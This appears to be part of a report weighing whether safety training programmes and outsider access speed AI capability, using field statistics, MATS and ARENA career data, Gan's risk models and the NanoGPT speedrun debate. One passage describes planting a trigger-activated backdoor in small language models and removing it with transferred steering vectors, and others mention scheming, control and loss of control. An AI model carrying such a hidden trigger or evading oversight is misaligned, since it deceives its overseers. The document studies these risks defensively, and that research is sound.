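Capability research may have its own steps that extra people can't speed up. If chips and data centres are the main limit on frontier progress, outsiders who speed up the rest of the work won't bring dangerous systems much closer. The reader who raised this point suspected that Soares sees few such steps left before AGI.

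The size of the effect also matters. In the economic models, doubling the research workforce once brings progress forward by about six months, even if the newcomers are as able as existing researchers. That is less than the one-year margin in Soares's example, but several doublings could use it up, and nobody knows how large the real margin is.

Some safety researchers doubt that newcomers help much, even when the work can be divided. They observe that talented people tend to start new lines of research instead of joining existing ones, so four times as many people don't finish the work in a quarter of the time. The counterargument is that separate attempts are useful when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. The best of 1,000 projects is then likely to be much better than the best of 100, though each project still takes a minimum number of years.

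### How large the safety field is

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2025, and about 500 more on policy, governance and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. The estimates rely on a final guess for each organisation, based on websites, LinkedIn and publications.

The safety field is so small that 60 equally able newcomers would enlarge its technical side by 10%. The same 60 people would enlarge capability research by a much smaller percentage, since OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees by then, though many of them don't do research. If the capability workforce is more than nine times as large as the safety workforce, a course could send nine graduates into capability research for each one in safety and still enlarge safety research by a greater percentage.

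According to the analysis, the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21% a year. One reader guessed from company headcounts and the number of machine learning papers that the capability workforce was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If safety grew by 21% a year and capability by 35%, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would fall by about 10% a year, or about 40% over five years.

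Neither growth rate is reliable. The analysis uses each organisation's present number of safety staff for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. That inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. The current figure may also be too low. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds more organisations, and suggested the true number could be 50% to 100% higher.

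The trend in research papers is more encouraging. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and the number of safety papers from 9 to 999, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

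The number of safety papers probably grew faster than the headcount because most of their authors don't work for safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, although the search probably missed some links. Some of the other authors may be entrants, but many are probably established researchers who changed topic, and the data don't show how many belong to each group.

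The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, defines safety more broadly and looks beyond the top conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over that period, growing much faster than Stanford HAI's count of all AI publications, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

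Safety's share of AI research has probably risen slightly since then. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research in the same years. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so safety's share was a little under 3%.

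Safety research grew fastest in some countries that started with little of it. Output rose by 1,481% in India and 365% in China, compared with 66% in the United States. Wider access may have contributed, though ETO's figures can't show this. Indian articles averaged 13 citations and American ones 48, but a country whose output is growing fast has a larger share of recent articles, which have had less time to be cited.

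### What counts as safety research

The conference figures include a lot of work that also improves AI products. Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, is the second largest category, with 457 of the 2,328 safety papers from all years. It overlaps with ordinary post-training. For example, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment.

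*A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributed the rise to the method's spread from safety research into standard practice. ChatGPT-style assistants depend on the method, so a newcomer who improves it may raise both speeds in the illustrative model.

The field has also moved away from the theoretical work that Soares considers slowest. In the same history, theory and strategy made up 67% of notable events between 2005 and 2013 but 6% between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. This shift makes it easier for newcomers to contribute, because an experiment on an existing model takes less preparation than a new theory. If Soares is right, much of the field's growth is in work that was never the main obstacle.

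Safety research could make up a rising share of AI papers and still fall behind the frontier, because most other AI papers have little effect on the strongest systems. If frontier models now improve almost twice as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, useful safety work must also progress almost twice as fast to keep the ratio in the illustrative model constant.

### What outsiders can do with open weights

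Open weights are particularly useful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers need to see and change the model's internal numbers. Interpretability is the largest category of safety research at the three conferences, with 657 papers.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders can develop safety methods on small models and transfer them to large ones. Its main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

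In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, so that it behaved badly only when the user's text contained a certain trigger. A steering vector almost eliminated this behaviour. The researchers then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, one with 1.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. The trigger had worked nearly every time in both larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time with the translated vector. Vectors made specifically for the larger models did only slightly better.

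A separate group found that models of different sizes arrange their vocabulary in similar ways. The group used this similarity to transfer seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model. Each experiment used less than $80 of computing, which is cheap even by the standards of the NanoGPT speedrun and easily affordable for a student.

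The results are encouraging, but they cover only small models, and frontier systems are far larger. A backdoor that researchers planted may also be easier to remove than an unwanted behavior that a model learned during ordinary training. The position paper is not an independent assessment of the backdoor experiment, because one of its co-authors also worked on the experiment.

Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to make every frontier company release a small version of each new model, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights, within three months of the original. They estimate that a version with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000 to produce and host. Outsiders could then study a model closely related to the latest frontier model instead of an older or unrelated one.

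They also expect these releases to help start-ups and speed up innovation, so the policy would probably raise both speeds in the illustrative model. Safety research may gain more, because the releases give interpretability researchers something to study that was previously unavailable, while capability researchers with a small model still can't test ideas at frontier scale. But small models can help capability research too, since Muon came from experiments on them. The study of LLaMA's release can't show which gains more, because its measure of activity doesn't separate safety work from capability work.

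### What outsiders cannot study

Some safety questions concern only the strongest models. A weak model may be unable to deceive the people who test it, so researchers can't learn much from it about whether a stronger one would. The conference analysis found 34 papers on scheming and deception, 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 9 on control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to). These numbers are low partly because much safety work appears only in reports and blog posts.

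Outsiders also depend on companies' staff for information and advice. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, depended on its staff's time inside the company. Company researchers co-author and supervise other people's safety papers. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, often on work that someone else led.

Papers with a co-author from one of the three companies make up at most about a tenth of the safety papers, so most published safety research apparently doesn't need one. That tenth may be unusually important, because its authors are more likely to have seen the models that matter most. If so, a shortage of supervisors and model access will limit additional newcomers, much as a shortage of chips limits capability researchers.

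### How productive safety research has to be

In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two models that replace the invented units with a probability of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The models cover the period between an AI that fully automates programming and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

Gan borrows the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75% figure is a judgement, and other estimates are much lower. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, give medians of 5% to 10%. The models are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the risk.

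Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger from every later model:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. More compute speeds up this learning, but with strongly diminishing returns:

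learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the company's learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from observing the models the company already runs. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% makes this learning about 1.6 times as fast. Giving safety all the compute, 20 times the usual amount, would make it only 2.74 times as fast.

Gan uses this to ask whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so all of them together take at least 17.2 months.

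The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises. Gan also describes a schedule that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. The company does only safety research for a year and then resumes development. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so it can develop at the original speed with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. The drawback is that customers get no service for all 30 months.

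The effect of a simpler rule depends even more clearly on how productive safety research is. The rule raises safety's share of compute to 25% and cuts capability research to 7.7%, which stretches the period to 30 months. At the assumed productivity, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the reduction is 15 points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability by 5 points because people live longer with dangerous models. If researchers can't make good use of extra time, it is therefore worth much less than Soares's example suggests.

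The model also gives some support to the view that safety researchers need capable systems. If all safety knowledge carries over to later models, the best time for a year-long pause devoted to safety is the very beginning. But if half of the knowledge becomes obsolete, and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time is about nine months in. Waiting until then has a modest benefit, lowering the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

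### What happens when companies race

The other model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), has three companies that each choose how much compute to devote to capability research. A company that speeds up improves its chance of commercial leadership but bears only part of the extra danger, which its rivals share. When safety research makes development less dangerous, each company has less reason to hold back.

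The next table shows what happens if a government sets safety's share of compute for all three companies.

| Safety's share of compute | Capability's share, chosen by the companies | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum possible) | 54% |

More productive safety research has a similar effect. In the table below, safety's share of compute stays at 5%. The middle column shows the probability if the companies keep capability research at 50%, and the last column shows it if they adjust.

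| Productivity of safety research | Companies keep their speed | Companies adjust their speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 89% |
| As assumed | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% |

When safety research becomes more productive, the companies use up between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by going faster. In the illustrative model, the speeds of safety and capability research were independent, so any increase in safety research counted in full. If Gan is right about the companies' incentives, faster safety research also speeds up capability research, so safety research has to gain more than the simple ratio implies.

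Doubling the productivity of safety research still lowers the risk more than giving it five times as much compute. Neither of Gan's models includes the number of researchers, but better ideas from newcomers would presumably appear as higher productivity. Wider access could therefore be valuable even if newcomers never get to use a company's chips. But nobody has measured how much existing safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, let alone how much newcomers would add.

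A shared limit on capability research would reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than either change. If the three companies jointly chose the speed that suited them best, they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

In the model, complete openness between the companies would have the same effect. If each company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so they would stop racing. In practice, companies publish late and leave a lot out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also omits outsiders, some of whom might use the published findings to build frontier systems of their own.

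## Whether training people for safety work also feeds capability research

A course that prepares people for safety research also prepares them for many capability jobs, because both kinds of work require knowing how neural networks learn, how to write training code and how to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. To remove a hidden backdoor from a language model, for example, a safety researcher trains the model a little further and measures whether its behaviour has changed. A capability researcher who wants the same model to be better at mathematics follows the same steps with different data and a different test. Frontier companies hire for both kinds of work.

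### What the programmes teach and whom they admit

An early example is the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), in which Redwood Research taught machine learning to good software engineers. The participants were likely to work on safety, but most of the teaching was not about safety.

ARENA, a bootcamp in London, based its curriculum partly on MLAB's. The five-week course covers the basics of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and tests of language models, and includes a final project. Participants write a copy of GPT-2 from scratch and learn to train models on human feedback. The organisers look for people likely to choose safety over general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both."

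Participants in the summer 2026 course rated their own skills before and after it. Their average confidence rose from 4.3 to 7.0 out of 10 for using PyTorch, and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The true gains are uncertain because people often misjudge their own skills. A capability team could use both skills.

MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with about 100 mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Fellows spend most of their time on a safety project instead of general lessons, and they seem to value the people more than the teaching. In a 2024 MATS survey, 82% of alumni who replied called their peers either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

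Both programmes mostly admit people who already have technical skills. ARENA had 571 applicants for its summer 2026 course, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of them had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight were already in safety jobs or fellowships. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 or so places at MATS that summer. The programmes therefore widen access to AI skills less than a free course does. They probably mainly affect what skilled people choose to work on.

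ARENA also makes its teaching materials available to people who study alone or in outside groups. It doesn't select these learners, and its reports don't cover what they do afterward.

### Where participants go

The most detailed published figures come from the 2024 MATS survey, which covered the first four programmes. It had 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI safety, 29% were doing independent safety research, and one person (1.4%) was working on capability.

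MATS originally reported that 7% of people worked on capability. It then removed two people who had finished the programme too late to be included and two who had answered late. Counting the late answers would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because it also left out other late replies. According to MATS, two of the three described jobs that involved pretraining at Anthropic, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

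People who leave the field may be less likely to answer a survey about it. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. If one in five of those 85 worked on capability research, the share among all alumni would be about 11%.

Someone at MATS has since given another figure in a forum comment. Career data collected over several years show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capability job, so capability jobs make up about 11% of the two groups combined. The survey implied a ratio of about 56 to one. The comment gives no sample size or definitions, but it suggests that the survey's 1.4% was too low.

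Any such figure depends on how jobs at frontier companies are classified. MATS says that alumni on these companies' safety teams generally described their work as safety, although some also ticked capability. The safety label fits someone who tests models for deception, but it applies less clearly to someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions, because that work also improves the product.

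A later MATS analysis uses confusing categories. Its table covers 106 alumni who answered a 2025 survey. The figures add up to 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier laboratories, so at least three quarters of these alumni would have to be at both. The text below the table gives only 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations. Either one set of figures is wrong or the labels don't mean what they appear to mean.

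A separate count avoids the problem of missing replies. Its author looked up 647 current participants and alumni of nine safety fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Some of that 4.5% may not do research, and the figure leaves out capability researchers at smaller companies. The author worked quickly and relied partly on personal judgement.

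ARENA surveys people on the last day of the course, so the answers are mostly about their plans. Across its three courses between September 2025 and June 2026, 82 participants took the final surveys. According to ARENA's reports, four people from the first course and six from the third had confirmed full-time safety jobs. The second course's report lists none, but ARENA says that 28 of its 29 participants were in a hiring process, applying for safety jobs or planning to apply. ARENA's advert for that course lists organisations that its alumni have joined, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not how many people joined each. A follow-up a year or two later would show how many people carried out their plans.

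### What participants would have done otherwise

Even perfect career data would not show a programme's effect, because that depends on what the participants would have done without the programme. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for a programme with 100 participants, of whom 72 go on to work on safety, 9 on capability and 19 on neither.

| Without the programme | Safety researchers gained | Capability researchers gained |
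|---|---|---|
| Many work on capability (30 safety, 40 capability, 30 neither) | 42 | −31 |
| Most work outside AI (20 safety, 0 capability, 80 neither) | 52 | 9 |
| Most work on safety (65 safety, 3 capability, 32 neither) | 7 | 6 |

Every row has eight safety jobs for each capability job. In the first row, the programme takes 31 people away from capability research, while in the last it adds almost as many people to capability research as to safety research.

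A training programme can easily get credit for jobs it did not cause. All six people with confirmed jobs at the end of ARENA's summer 2026 course had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits the course with two of those.

MATS alumni report that the programme had a large effect on their research. In the 2024 survey, 78% of those asked said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. But Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has suggested that participants would often have looked for funding and a mentor on their own otherwise. He also described many rejected applicants as very proficient, including some who had done safety research. People like these might have ended up in safety anyway, though perhaps later or with weaker guidance.

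MATS advertised for someone to study these effects. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), calls MATS's understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be." One good method would be to compare the last people MATS admitted with the first people on its waiting list. The two groups should be similar in ability and in their interest in safety, so a difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme.

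### The programmes' defence

In 2023, MATS replied to critics who said that safety programmes were growing too fast and contributing to capability research. It first argued that most participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was already a graduate student in a technical subject, and only 10% were undergraduates.

MATS also tried to discourage people who mainly wanted an AI career. It advertised mostly within the safety community, asked applicants about the risks of AI, and required knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course. It paid much less than an internship at a technology company. These measures probably filtered out some people with no interest in safety, though someone could still join for good reasons and later take a better-paid capability job.

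Some of the filters have since weakened. By early 2026 MATS was sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who build AI. In the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that selection put little emphasis on broad knowledge of the field. Previous research and technical skill, which capability employers also value, counted for more. About 20% of participants had no bachelor's degree yet, twice the 2023 share of undergraduates.

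The main argument in the 2023 reply holds even if the filters are imperfect. MATS estimated that one more typical participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capability researchers. It reasoned that most capability researchers work on things that hardly affect the risk, such as image generation, and that safety still has many easy problems left. The more recent forum comment gives a higher estimate of about 100, with 10 as a plausible value. Neither estimate comes with a calculation.

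A forum user illustrated the argument with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field. Capability researchers increase by 5% and safety researchers by 50%, so the ratio of the first group to the second falls from 10 to 7. If research speeds up in proportion to the number of people, the illustrative model from the previous section gives 7.1 units of safety work before dangerous systems arrive, instead of 5. But those systems arrive about six months sooner, which leaves less time for any safety work that extra people can't speed up.

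The weakest part of this defence is the word "typical." Two of the three MATS alumni who reported capability work had jobs involving pretraining at Anthropic, where a good idea can improve one of the world's strongest models. Comparing them with someone who works on image generation understates their effect. At eight safety jobs per capability job, the programme still helps on balance unless one capability researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good. That seems unlikely for most capability researchers, but it is possible for an exceptional one.

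The job market could also push graduates towards capability research. Kidd said that safety organisations have money and want to hire, but that many people who retrain don't reach the required standard. Managers want researchers who can soon lead others. Someone who narrowly misses a safety job may still be well qualified for an ordinary machine learning job, but none of the surveys reports how often this happens.

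Restricting the programmes would also hold back the safety field. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that warnings against building a mass movement discouraged the field's growth, while frontier companies kept doubling or tripling each year. If those companies can find enough engineers elsewhere, a smaller ARENA would hardly slow them down, but it would leave safety organisations with fewer candidates.

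### A dispute over publishing speedrun methods

The same worry applies to what people publish while they learn. In 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun contestant who had no job in AI wrote a post on an AI safety forum describing the contest's recent improvements. Several readers objected that the forum should not help advance open capability research, even slightly. One added that such posts do more harm the better they are.

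The contestant wanted to contribute to safety by understanding AI systems deeply, and had found capability work the quickest way to learn because timed runs give clear feedback. Safety research seldom gives such clear feedback, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

A critic who had learned about AI in a similar way agreed that safety researchers need to understand capability, but thought people could follow the research closely without adding to it. The critic had deliberately kept their own ideas offline. Safety research is also difficult partly because it lacks quick feedback. If researchers had a score that reliably measured safety, they could improve it the way contestants improve their times. Practice on problems with a reliable score may therefore teach little about the hardest part of safety research.

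The contestant replied that frontier companies were surely far ahead, and compared the dispute to asking whether a school chemistry lesson would lead to nuclear weapons. Another reader thought biology was a better comparison. Nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, but biology has many simple questions that nobody has examined, so a bright student who tries to grow a little-studied pathogen might discover something new and dangerous.

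The same reader thought the speedrun was fairly safe, more like finding a better way to grow a common bacterium, and advised watching for the point at which a hobby produces something a frontier company would use. The makers of leading open-weight models were already using Muon, so the chemistry comparison is too reassuring about the contest as a whole. There is no similar evidence of companies using the improvements in the post, and the contest's code was already public.

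Other readers thought the post had some value for forecasting. The record had started falling again, which was a reason not to assume that progress had stopped. A forecaster needs the record times and perhaps the amount of work behind them, but not instructions for repeating each improvement.

Safety courses can mostly avoid feeding capability research by teaching known methods. A student who rebuilds GPT-2 gets quick feedback and learns how training works without giving frontier companies anything new. The risk starts later, when the student has an original idea and has to decide whether to publish it.

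### Whether human-feedback training hastened commercial AI

Safety research can advance capability even if everyone involved stays in safety. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

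Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and other researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but commercial chatbots came to depend on it.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work." People often compare capability to an aeroplane's engine and safety to its steering. Kidd argued that passengers will board only if the plane goes where they want, and that their fares then pay for a bigger engine. Training with human feedback made models easier to direct, which helped start the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT.

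Kidd was evenly split on whether the research had sped up capability unnecessarily. The idea was already circulating, so someone else would probably have developed the method soon. This equally reduces the blame its inventors deserve for hastening commercial AI and the credit they deserve for making models safer. The defence of the training programmes has the same weakness, because training participants who would have done similar work anyway adds little harm or benefit.

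Kidd thinks a delay of one or two years might not have helped safety much either, because so few people worked on it then. The field had the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022, by the estimates in the previous section. Two more years at that size would have added about 600 years of work, roughly what the field of 2025 could do in one year. Kidd also thinks that ChatGPT attracted many of the newcomers, and that better models made some safety experiments possible for the first time.

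That calculation treats all safety work as divisible among researchers. In the slow theoretical work that Soares describes, researchers who arrive later cannot make up for two lost years, however many of them there are. Funders might also have used the delay to build up the field, a possibility Kidd raised. Kidd may see the boom more favourably than others do because the programme Kidd runs grew rapidly after ChatGPT.

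The problem is likely to return in a stronger form with AI systems that can do safety research themselves. According to Kidd, much of the safety field's money and staff now support a plan to build such systems. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, found this uncomfortably close to AI that improves itself. An agent that can design an experiment, run it and interpret the result can do so for safety or capability research. Its effect would depend on which research a company assigns it to and how much compute each kind receives.
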